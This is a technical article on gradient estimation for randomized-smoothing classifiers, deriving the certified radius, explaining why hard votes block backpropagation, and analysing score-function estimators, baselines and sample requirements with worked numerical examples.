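# Gradient estimation for classifiers with non-differentiable decisions: the Gumbel-softmax relaxation and Monte Carlo estimators

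## Smoothed classifiers and why their votes have no gradient

A classifier outputs a label, which cannot change by a small amount, so the label has no useful gradient with respect to the input. This matters in particular for randomized smoothing, a method that turns an ordinary classifier into one with provable resistance to small changes in its input. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes a vote among the labels. People who attack these systems and people who want stronger guarantees both want to know how the vote shares change with the input. Differentiating the votes directly gives zero, although the true gradient is usually not zero.

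The base classifier, the ordinary network underneath, first turns the input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) into one raw score per class, called a logit. The argmax then picks the class with the highest logit. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 2.1, 1.9 and −0.5, the argmax returns "cat". The softmax is a smoother alternative that exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which turns these three logits into probabilities of about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04.

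The gradient of a function lists its slope with respect to each input coordinate and points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Attackers rely on gradients to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network returns a wrong label. Many defences against such attacks were supported only by experiments, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later defeated most of them. This led to interest in defences with guarantees.

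### The vote and its two versions

Write f for the base classifier and ε for a draw of Gaussian noise that shifts every input coordinate independently, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. For a class c, the decision indicator 1[f(x+ε) = c] equals 1 if the base classifier outputs c on the noisy input and 0 otherwise. The hard vote share is its average over all possible noise:

p_c(x) = P(f(x+ε) = c) = E[1[f(x+ε) = c]]

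The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest hard vote share.

The soft vote share replaces each vote with the softmax probability of class c on the noisy input, then averages in the same way. It can differ greatly from the hard vote share. If every noisy copy of a picture produced the three logits above, "cat" would have a hard vote share of 1 and a soft vote share of 0.53. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) note in their paper on *MACER*, a method for training smoothed classifiers, that multiplying the logits by an ever larger constant before the softmax closes this gap almost everywhere.

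### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same label at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the hard vote share of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared changes over all coordinates. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the certified radius is about 0.73. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

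In outline, the proof for two classes starts with a fixed shift δ of the input and all base classifiers that give class A a vote share of p_A at x. Among these, the classifier that loses the most votes for A under the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share for A at the shifted point is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since this worst case is a possible classifier, nobody can certify a larger ball from the vote shares at x alone. Certifying a larger ball requires further information, such as vote shares at other points or their gradient.

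The argument does not depend on the network's internal workings. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still gives this black-box property as the reason randomized smoothing applies to any classifier without modification.

For a neural network, however, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. Then they draw 100,000 fresh copies, count the votes for that class and compute a lower confidence bound, a number that falls below the true p_A with probability at least 99.9%. They use one minus that bound for p_B, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. It has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the label changes.

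Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up gives too loose a bound when the other votes are spread over many classes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a separate bound on p_B can certify inputs whose winner holds less than half the vote. However, several confidence bounds must then hold at once, so each one gets a smaller share of the permitted error.

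The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all the votes agree, certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples. In the 2019 experiments, one certificate took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 110 seconds for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that certification still typically requires tens of thousands of noisy forward passes per input, and they propose a method to avoid this.

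### A staircase under a smooth curve

The radius R depends on x only through the vote shares p_A and p_B, so we can compute its gradient from theirs with the chain rule. The difficult step is getting the gradients of the vote shares.

In a simple example, the input has one coordinate, and the base classifier outputs class 1 if x ≥ 0 and class 0 otherwise. The noise has σ = 1, and the five draws are −1.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. At x = 0, three of the five noisy inputs are at or above zero, so the counted share for class 1 is 0.6. If x moves to 0.2 with the same draws, all five noisy inputs shift to the right, but none crosses zero, so the share stays at 0.6. It changes only when x reaches 0.4, where the second noisy input reaches zero and the share jumps to 0.8.

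The expected share, by contrast, does have a gradient. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the Gaussian average of a step function is Φ(x/σ), a smooth S-shaped curve.

| Input x | Counted share, five draws | Slope of counted share | Expected share | Slope of expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
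| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

More draws make the second column more accurate but don't change the third. With 100,000 draws, the staircase would look identical to the curve on a plot, but each stair would still be flat, so the slope would be zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. The same holds for an image classifier. For fixed noise draws, the counted share changes only when some noisy copy crosses a decision boundary, and it is constant between crossings. Zhai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train a network for a larger certified radius. The expectation is differentiable in theory, but its Monte Carlo estimate (the average over random draws used in its place) is a sum of indicator functions and is not differentiable.

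Comparing the vote counts at two inputs far enough apart to span many of their steps gives a slope, but only along the direction between the inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and a full gradient would need a separate comparison for each.

### Why the gradient cannot move inside the average

Backpropagating through each noisy copy and averaging the results gives the average of the gradients, but we need the gradient of the average. The two are equal for many functions but not for an indicator, and the step classifier shows where the difference comes from.

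If x moves right by a small distance d, the vote of a given draw changes only if the noisy input was within d of the boundary. This happens with probability of about φ(x)·d, where φ is the Gaussian density. A vote that changes does so by 1, so its rate of change over the step is 1/d. The average rate over all draws is therefore about φ(x)·d × 1/d = φ(x), however small d becomes. At x = 0 that is 0.40, as in the table. Taking the limit for each draw before averaging gives zero instead. Once d is small enough, the step no longer carries a given draw's noisy input over the boundary, so that draw's rate of change is zero, and so is the average over all draws. The slope is lost because it comes entirely from draws that become rarer as d shrinks, while their rates of change grow.

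*Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), a robotics paper, reports the same failure for the same step function, so the problem is not limited to classifiers. The failure comes from the jump, since *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* shows that the average of the sample gradients is correct for a function with only a kink, such as one that is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives continuity as the condition for moving the gradient inside the expectation. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives the slightly stronger condition of absolute continuity, which means that you can rebuild the function by adding up its slopes. A step function fails this condition because its slopes add up to zero. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation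 in Machine Learning*, conclude that the pathwise estimator, which backpropagates through the function at each sample, is unusable for discontinuous functions.

Two remedies remain. One is to change the function, putting something smooth in place of the argmax so that the exchange becomes legitimate. The softmax is the simplest choice, and Gumbel-softmax, which adds a further source of noise to the logits, is a more elaborate one. The other remedy leaves the votes hard and differentiates the noise density. Write the vote share as an integral over noisy inputs y:

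p_c(x) = ∫ 1[f(y) = c] · N(y; x, σ²I) dy

where N(y; x, σ²I) is the density at y of Gaussian noise centred on x. The indicator now depends on y alone, and x appears only in the density, which is perfectly smooth. This is the starting point of the score-function estimator. It also explains why the expected share is smooth in the first place. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) includes a lemma to this effect for noise whose density is differentiable and positive everywhere, and warns that uniform noise, whose density has sharp edges, may leave the average of a discontinuous function non-differentiable.

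### Bias, variance and what a gradient is for

A gradient estimate computed from random draws can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repetitions with fresh noise and the true gradient. Variance is the spread of the estimates around their average. Averaging independent samples divides the variance by their number, but it does not reduce a bias that comes from differentiating the wrong function. The naive calculation for the step classifier returns zero on every repetition, so it has no variance, but at x = 0 its bias is as large as the true slope, 0.40.

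Whether a gradient estimator is biased also depends on which function's gradient it is meant to estimate. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* notes that a Gumbel-softmax gradient is unbiased for the smoothed function and biased for the original. Likewise, a perfect estimate of the soft vote share's gradient may be a poor estimate of the hard vote share's gradient.

How much either fault matters depends on the use. An attack takes a series of small steps, each of which needs a direction that lowers the correct class's share of the vote. The attacker can check the result afterwards by counting votes, so a moderate bias is tolerable. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call a direct attack on the hard vote "somewhat ill-behaved" because of the argmax, and attack the soft vote share instead. Their strongest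 attack used a biased gradient estimate. They also tried an unbiased estimate and found it weak, and they guessed that high variance was the cause.

A certification search uses the gradient to look for a better centre. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, start from an input with certified radius r₁ and look for a nearby point whose own radius r₂, minus the distance between the two points, exceeds r₁. Any such point will do. A bad gradient wastes samples on poor candidates but cannot by itself make a certificate false, provided that fresh votes and a valid confidence bound support the radius at the new centre. The length of the step matters as well as its direction, because the distance moved is subtracted from the new radius. A result that Cohen and colleagues cite in a footnote implies that the radius from exact vote shares can never grow by more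 than this distance. With exact shares the subtraction would therefore cancel any gain, so an improvement of this simple kind can come only from the difference between estimated and exact shares.

Many more samples are needed when the certificate uses the gradient, because the guarantee then depends on the bound on the gradient's error. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) estimates that plain sampling would then require 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image.

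## The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator keeps the hard votes and differentiates the noise density N(y; x, σ²I), the only part of the vote-share integral that depends on x. This density is a constant times exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2σ²)), and the chain rule gives

∇ₓN(y; x, σ²I) = N(y; x, σ²I) · (y − x)/σ²

The density reappears on the right, which makes the integral an average over the noise once more. With ε = y − x,

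∇p_c(x) = E[1[f(x+ε) = c] · ε] / σ²

We can estimate this gradient by drawing N noise vectors, running the base classifier on each noisy input, adding up the noise vectors for which it returned label c, and dividing the sum by Nσ².

The derivation moved a derivative inside an integral, the same exchange that fails for backpropagation through hard votes. Mohamed and colleagues list sufficient conditions for the exchange in the score-function estimator. The density must be continuously differentiable in its parameters, its product with the function must be integrable and differentiable, and some integrable function must bound the size of the product's derivative. The decision indicator never exceeds 1 and Gaussian tails fall off quickly, so the conditions hold near any given input. Cullen and colleagues use an "approximately equal" sign at this step in deriving the formula for smoothed classifiers,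 and they label the method "Approximate" in their experiments. For Gaussian noise the step is exact, and the only approximation comes from the finite number of draws.

Each draw contributes a vector whose expected value is the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased for any number of draws. It also needs no backpropagation, because only the label of each noisy copy enters the formula. Salman and colleagues point out that this saves time and memory, since the program does not have to store the network's intermediate values. The same N labels give the gradients for all classes, because each noise vector is added to the sum for the class assigned to its noisy copy.

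The formula equals the vote share of c times the average noise among the draws labeled c, divided by σ². If the copies labeled "cat" are mostly shifted in one direction, moving the input in that direction raises the vote share of "cat". If the label does not depend on the noise, the average noise among the draws labeled c is zero, and so is the gradient.

The score-function formula can give the wrong slope when the density is not smooth. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a uniform draw between 0 and θ. Its average is θ/2, so the slope with respect to θ is 1/2, but the formula returns −1/2. Raising θ lowers the density inside the interval and also raises the interval's upper end, and the formula captures only the first effect. This problem does not arise with a Gaussian, because its density has no edge.

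### Names and origins

Researchers in several fields found this estimator independently. According to Mohamed and colleagues, it first appeared in work by Miller (1967) on the design of stable nuclear reactors and by Rubinstein (1969) on Monte Carlo optimisation. The name "score function" is unrelated to the class scores that a network outputs and comes from statistics, where the score is the gradient of a log density with respect to its parameters. For Gaussian noise with mean x and variance σ², the score of a sample y is (y − x)/σ².

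Researchers who studied queues in the late 1980s called it the likelihood-ratio method, after a slightly different derivation. Suppose we have counted the votes at x and want the share at a nearby point x + δ without running the network again. We can keep the old noisy inputs and give each one a weight, the ratio of its density under the new centre to its density under the old:

w(ε) = exp(ε·δ/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

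Copies in the direction of δ now get more weight, and copies on the other side get less. The weighted share changes smoothly with δ, and its gradient at δ = 0 is the score-function estimate. The method avoids the flat steps of the counted share because the noisy inputs stay where they are, so none has to cross a boundary. For the step classifier and its five draws, the three votes for class 1 at x = 0 give an estimate of (0.2 + 0.7 + 1.5)/5 = 0.48, compared with a true slope of 0.40.

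In machine learning, the score-function estimator is usually called REINFORCE, a name from a 1992 paper by Williams on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries random actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Here the noisy input is the action, and a vote for class c earns a reward of 1.

The robustness literature mostly speaks of Stein's lemma, after a 1981 paper by the statistician Charles Stein. For a smooth function F, such as the softmax probability of one class, the lemma states that

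E[∇F(x+ε)] = E[ε · F(x+ε)] / σ²

The left side is the average that the pathwise estimator computes, and the right side is the score-function form. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* derives one from the other using integration by parts. For the soft vote share, both estimators therefore have the same average and differ only in variance and the amount of computation they need. For a hard vote, the left side is zero, so the equality fails, but the right side is still the correct gradient of the vote share.

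### Smoothing as a tool and smoothing as the target

The same formula is the basis of Gaussian smoothing in zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values and not its derivatives. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (Gao and Sener, 2022) traces the method to Matyas (1965) and to Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017). To minimise a function F, the method evaluates F at randomly perturbed points and multiplies each value by its perturbation. The average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of F, but a biased estimate of the gradient of F itself. For example, smoothing u³ with noise of standard deviation 0.1 changes the slope from 3u² to 3u² + 0.03. Making the noise smaller can reduce the bias.

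This bias does not arise for a smoothed classifier, because we want the gradient of its average vote under the noise level σ that the defender has chosen.

However, the fixed noise rules out some improvements. Gao and Sener reduce the error of their estimates by changing the distribution of the perturbations, for instance by replacing each Gaussian coordinate with a fair coin flip between −1 and +1. They analyse the limit of very small perturbations, where the choice of distribution does not change the function they want to optimise. A defence with σ = 0.5 is far from that limit. If an attacker replaced the Gaussian noise with coin flips but kept the formula, the estimate of the vote share's gradient would generally be biased.

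Evolution strategies apply the formula to a network's weights instead of its input. The program adds Gaussian noise to the weights many times, measures a reward for each perturbed network, and moves the weights along the reward-weighted average of the noise. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained this way with models trained by reinforcement learning. In its account of earlier theory, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that the updates consistently tracked the network's gradient with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands of perturbed networks. Successful fine-tuning does not show that a few samples are enough to recover a gradient.

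### A worked example with a flat boundary

Take an input with two coordinates, and a base classifier that outputs A if the first coordinate is at least 0 and B otherwise. The region for A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let σ = 0.5 and x = (0.5, 0), so the boundary is 0.5 away, or exactly one standard deviation of the noise. Three quantities then have exact values:

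- The vote share for A is Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1) = 0.841.
- Its gradient is (φ(1)/σ, 0) = (0.484, 0), which points straight away from the boundary.
- The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.841) = 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary.

The second coordinate of the gradient is zero because noise along the boundary does not affect the vote. Five illustrative draws give the following estimate.

| Noise vector | Noisy input | Label | Added to the sum for A |
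| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.70, 0.20) | (−0.20, 0.20) | B | nothing |
| (−0.35, −0.25) | (0.15, −0.25) | A | (−0.35, −0.25) |
| (0.10, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.60) | A | (0.10, 0.60) |
| (0.25, −0.30) | (0.75, −0.30) | A | (0.25, −0.30) |
| (0.65, 0.15) | (1.15, 0.15) | A | (0.65, 0.15) |

The sum is (0.65, 0.20). Dividing by Nσ² = 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 gives (0.52, 0.16), which is close to the true gradient, partly by luck. If the first noise vector had been (−0.40, 0.20), that copy would also have received label A, and the estimate would have been (0.20, 0.32), which is 58 degrees off the true direction. In that case all five votes agree, and the estimate is the average noise vector divided by σ². Any classifier that gave these five points the same label would produce the same estimate, however far away its boundary was. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from every vote would make this estimate zero.

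### How steep a vote share can be

The score-function formula also limits the size of the gradient. Pick any direction, given by a vector u of length 1. The slope of the vote share in that direction is

u · ∇p = E[1[f(x+ε) = c] · s] / σ, where s = ε·u/σ

Here s is the noise along u in units of σ, so it follows a standard Gaussian. Each noisy input that the base classifier labels c contributes its value of s to the slope. For a fixed vote share p, the slope is therefore largest when the classifier gives label c to the fraction p of noisy inputs with the largest s, which are those with s ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Salman and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. Under any other assignment, some inputs labeled c have a smaller s than some inputs with other labels, and swapping them increases the slope without changing p.

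The region s ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p) is a half-space. Integrating s·φ(s) over it gives φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and since this holds for every direction u,

‖∇p‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ

Half-spaces reach this limit. In the worked example, φ(1)/0.5 = 0.484, which is the length of the gradient we found directly. The proof requires only that each vote lie between 0 and 1, so the same limit holds for the soft vote share.

The limit on the slope falls from 0.399/σ at a vote share of p = 0.5 to 0.0034/σ at p = 0.999. An almost unanimous vote therefore changes slowly at first, whatever the base classifier's decision boundaries.

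We can remove this dependence by measuring the vote share on a different scale. The derivative of Φ⁻¹(p) with respect to p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the chain rule gives

‖∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) ≤ 1/σ

Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so moving the input by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ. The vote share at distance d therefore lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives these bounds in closed form. In the worked example, the share for A at any point 0.25 away must lie between 0.691 and 0.933.

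This gives a second proof of the certified radius. For the label to change, the winning class's Φ⁻¹(p_A) must fall and some rival class's Φ⁻¹(p_B) must rise until they meet. Each can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap closes by at most 2/σ per unit. The input must therefore move at least (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is R. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reaches the same result by integration, dividing each small change in vote share by the steepest slope possible at that share and adding up the resulting distances.

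A single slope limit for all values of p would give a much weaker certificate. *GREAT Score* (2023), a paper on measuring robustness, uses such a limit, √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. Salman and colleagues show that this limit would cap the certified radius at about 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote, whereas R grows without bound as p_A approaches 1.

Knowing what a classifier's class scores add up to can tighten the 1/σ limit. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) considers classifiers whose scores add up to r. With r = 0.8 and a smoothed score of 0.7, its formula lowers the limit to about 0.47/σ. Hard vote shares always add up to 1, and for r = 1 the formula gives the usual 1/σ limit.

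The same argument limits how fast the certified radius R can change. When the input moves by d, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and σΦ⁻¹(p_B) each change by at most d. R is half their difference, so it also changes by at most d while the top class stays the same. This holds even if a different class becomes the runner-up, because the maximum of several functions that each change by at most d also changes by at most d. The half-space again reaches the limit, since moving 0.1 away from the boundary raises the radius from 0.5 to 0.6. This proves the earlier claim that a better centre cannot produce a gain when the vote shares are exact.

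### The gradient of the certified radius

Applying the chain rule to R gives

∇R = (σ/2) · [ ∇p_A / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) − ∇p_B / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B)) ]

In the worked example, ∇p_A and ∇p_B are equal and opposite, each with length 0.484, and both denominators are φ(1) = 0.242. The length of ∇R is therefore 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1, the largest value the Lipschitz property permits. Where two classes tie for second place, R usually has a kink and so has no gradient.

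The denominators cause trouble when a vote share is close to 0 or 1. The table lists the factor by which the formula multiplies the gradient of a vote share, excluding the common factor σ/2. This factor is the same for p and 1 − p, so a runner-up with a share of 0.001 has the same factor as a winner with 0.999.

| Vote share p | Steepest possible slope, times σ | Multiplier 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
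| 0.5 | 0.399 | 2.5 |
| 0.841 | 0.242 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0267 | 37.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0034 | 297 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0004 | 2,526 |

This is harmless with exact gradients, because the steepest possible slope of p_A shrinks in proportion as the multiplier grows, so the length of ∇R never exceeds 1. But the multiplier also enlarges the sampling error in an estimated gradient. If σ = 0.5 and the estimate of ∇p_A is off by a vector of length 0.01, this adds an error of about 0.01 to ∇R at a vote share of 0.841. At 0.999, it adds about 0.74, compared with a maximum length of 1 for the true gradient.

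Cullen and colleagues divide ∇R by its length before each step of their search. This keeps the steps from becoming huge but does not make their direction more accurate. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the true gradient may be smaller than the sampling error, and dividing the estimate by its length scales both by the same factor.

If all the sampled votes agree, the counted share is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Using the lower confidence bound instead avoids this, but the multiplier is still large, about 3,600 for a 99.9% bound after 100,000 unanimous votes. The plug-in estimate of ∇R is also biased in general. The score-function estimates of ∇p_A and ∇p_B are unbiased, but the plug-in estimate divides them by nonlinear functions of estimated vote shares.

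Zhai and colleagues encountered the same multipliers when they trained a network to have a larger certified radius. They used soft vote shares and differentiated with respect to the network's weights, but the factor 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) still appears, and they report that maximising the radius directly makes the gradients explode. They instead used a hinge loss, whose gradient is zero for an input once the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) reaches a set value. Inputs with nearly unanimous votes then drop out of the robustness part of the loss, and the multipliers for the remaining inputs stay bounded. The bound is loose, though. With the cutoff of 8 used in their experiments, the multiplier in a two-class problem can still reach about 7,500.

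## How many samples a usable gradient needs

If the decision boundary is flat, we can calculate the sampling error of an estimated gradient almost exactly. The error is large for images because every input coordinate adds noise to the estimate, while only one direction affects the vote.

### Variance on a half-space

We consider a base classifier that outputs A on a half-space in d dimensions. The noise is ε = σz, where each coordinate of z is a standard Gaussian and the first coordinate axis is perpendicular to the boundary. The classifier then outputs A whenever z₁ ≥ −a, where a = Φ⁻¹(p) and p is the vote share for A. Each draw contributes I·z/σ to the estimate, where I is 1 if the classifier outputs A and 0 otherwise.

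In the other d − 1 coordinates, the noise has no influence on the vote. The contribution there has mean zero and variance p/σ², since a fraction p of the draws add their noise in full and the rest add nothing. Summing over all coordinates and averaging N draws gives a total variance of

[pd − aφ(a) − φ(a)²] / (Nσ²) ≈ pd/(Nσ²)

The two small terms come from the first coordinate. Together they have a magnitude below 0.4, whereas pd is usually in the thousands for an image.

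Now subtract a baseline b from every vote, so that each draw contributes (I − b)·z/σ. The noise averages to zero, so this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In each coordinate along the boundary, the variance becomes

E[(I − b)²]/σ² = [p(1−p) + (p − b)²]/σ²

The total variance is smallest when the baseline b equals the vote share p, where it is about p(1−p)d/(Nσ²). This baseline halves the variance at p = 0.5 and divides it by 100 at p = 0.99, because without it 99 of every 100 draws in the latter case would add a full noise vector while providing almost no information about where the boundary lies.

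### From variance to direction

An attack or a search often moves a fixed distance at each step, so the direction of the gradient estimate matters more than its length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how well their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a small step, the cosine is also the fraction of the best possible change in vote share that the step achieves.

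The estimate is the true gradient, of length φ(a)/σ, plus a random error. In thousands of dimensions this error is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and its length varies little from one set of draws to the next. The expected cosine is therefore about

1 / √(1 + vd/(Nφ(a)²))

where v is p without a baseline and p(1−p) with the vote share as baseline. The noise level cancels, since a larger σ shrinks the gradient and the error equally.

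A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. For p = 0.5, 128 samples and no baseline, vd/N is 12 and φ(0)² is 0.159, so the cosine is 1/√76.4, or about 0.11. The table gives more cases.

| Vote share | Baseline | 128 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | none | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | vote share | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
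| 0.9 | vote share | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | none | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | vote share | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.018 with the gradient. At p = 0.99, with 1,000 samples and no baseline, the estimate is barely better aligned than that, and about one estimate in five points towards a lower vote share instead of a higher one.

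These numbers support Salman and colleagues' guess that high variance weakened their unbiased attack, which they tried with up to 128 samples and no baseline. Although they applied the formula to softmax probabilities, the variance should be similar because a confident network's probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. At a vote share of 0.99, subtracting a baseline would have helped as much as taking 100 times as many samples. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the plain estimator than against one with a baseline.

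For ImageNet, d is 150,528, which is 49 times as large as for CIFAR-10, so the same cosine takes 49 times as many samples. With 1,000 samples at p = 0.5, the cosine is 0.046 without a baseline and 0.065 with one. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 with the baseline takes about 1,600 samples for CIFAR-10 and 79,000 for ImageNet at p = 0.5, and about 14,000 and 700,000 at p = 0.99. A standard certificate uses 100,000 samples, so a single rough gradient for a confidently classified ImageNet picture can take more samples than the certificate.

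Real classifiers need more samples than a half-space with the same vote share. In high dimensions the squared length of a noise vector is within a few percent of dσ² for most draws, so the total variance depends almost entirely on the vote share. The gradient's length also depends on the shape of the region, and a half-space has the longest gradient possible for its vote share. A classifier whose gradient is half as long needs four times as many samples to reach the same cosine.

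Some of the error would remain even if the classifier returned a precise number for each noisy copy. Gao and Sener show that with exact values of a smooth function, very small perturbations and L random directions in d dimensions, the mean squared error is (d+1)/L times the squared length of the gradient. With 128 directions on CIFAR-10, that gives a cosine of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for hard votes at p = 0.5, so near a tie most of the error comes from the dimension. At p = 0.99, hard votes multiply the relative error by a further 14.

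Gao and Sener also reduce the mean squared error by using smaller perturbations. In their setting, this is equivalent to multiplying the estimate by a number below 1, which doesn't change its direction, so it would not help a search that divides each gradient by its length.

### Choosing the baseline

The true vote share is unknown, but the votes themselves provide a good substitute. The leave-one-out baseline for a draw is the vote share among the other N − 1 draws. It is independent of that draw's own noise, so the estimate stays unbiased. The calculation reduces to subtracting the counted share p̂ from every vote and dividing by N − 1 where the plain formula divides by N. This gives

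N/(N−1) · p̂(1−p̂) · (m_A − m_rest) / σ²

where m_A is the average noise vector among the draws that voted for A and m_rest the average among the others. In the five-draw example from the previous section, the estimate changes from (0.52, 0.16) to (0.69, −0.12), while the true gradient is (0.484, 0). The length gets worse, but the angle to the true direction falls from 17 to 10 degrees.

This form also explains why the gradient is hard to estimate at confident inputs. At p = 0.99, 1,000 draws include about ten that dissent from the majority class, and these provide nearly all the information about direction. On CIFAR-10, the noise vector of each dissenting draw has a length of about 55σ, but its component towards the boundary averages only 2.7σ, which gives a cosine of 0.048. Averaging ten such vectors raises the cosine by a factor of √10, to 0.15. With 128 draws, there is a 28% chance that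 none dissent, in which case the estimate is zero. For a half-space, one dissenting draw is enough to guarantee that the leave-one-out estimate does not point the wrong way, because every dissenting draw lies further in the direction of the boundary than every agreeing one.

Another common baseline is F(x), the function's value at the unperturbed point. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, show that the usual finite-difference estimator, which subtracts F(x) from each perturbed value, is REINFORCE with F(x) as its baseline. For a hard classifier, F(x) is the classifier's vote on the noise-free input, normally 1 for the winning class. Setting b = 1 in the variance formula gives a factor of 1 − p. This is almost as good as using the vote share at p = 0.99, but no better than using no baseline at p = 0.5.

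*Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* reports the same pattern in measurements on sorting and shortest-path problems, whose outputs are also zeros and ones. The leave-one-out baseline consistently gave the lowest variance, but whether using F(x) as the baseline gave lower variance than using no baseline depended on the problem.

Qiu and colleagues tested a better baseline in an attack that used only function values, against a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Replacing the baseline F(x) with an average of the sampled values cut the number of iterations from 2,330 to 1,240 with one update rule and from 6,530 to 3,260 with another. The benefit is a constant factor, however. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) uses a leave-one-out baseline weighted by the squared lengths of the score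 vectors, and proves an improvement in the constant of its convergence bound but not in the rate. For images, the weighting would make little difference because the noise vectors have nearly equal lengths.

The baseline can also come from earlier steps. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, estimate it from past samples, giving more weight to those from nearby points. Their variance bound contains a term proportional to the baseline's squared error. For votes, the corresponding term is (p − b)². A baseline that is off by 0.05 raises the variance by 1% at p = 0.5 and by 25% at p = 0.99.

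### Antithetic pairs

Antithetic sampling draws noise in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, and multiplies ε by the difference between the two resulting votes. *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) calls it the most common way to reduce variance in evolution strategies.

On a half-space with p ≥ 0.5, the votes of a pair differ only if |z₁| exceeds a, which has probability 2(1−p). Each pair contributes half the difference in votes times z/σ, so its variance is about (1−p)d/(2σ²). For a budget of N votes we get N/2 pairs and a total variance of

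(1−p)d / (Nσ²)

For the same number of votes, the vote-share baseline has variance p(1−p)d/(Nσ²), which is always lower than the variance with pairs. At p = 0.5 the pairs have twice the variance, because the two votes in a pair are always opposite and so half the votes add no information. At p = 0.99 the two variances differ by only 1%.

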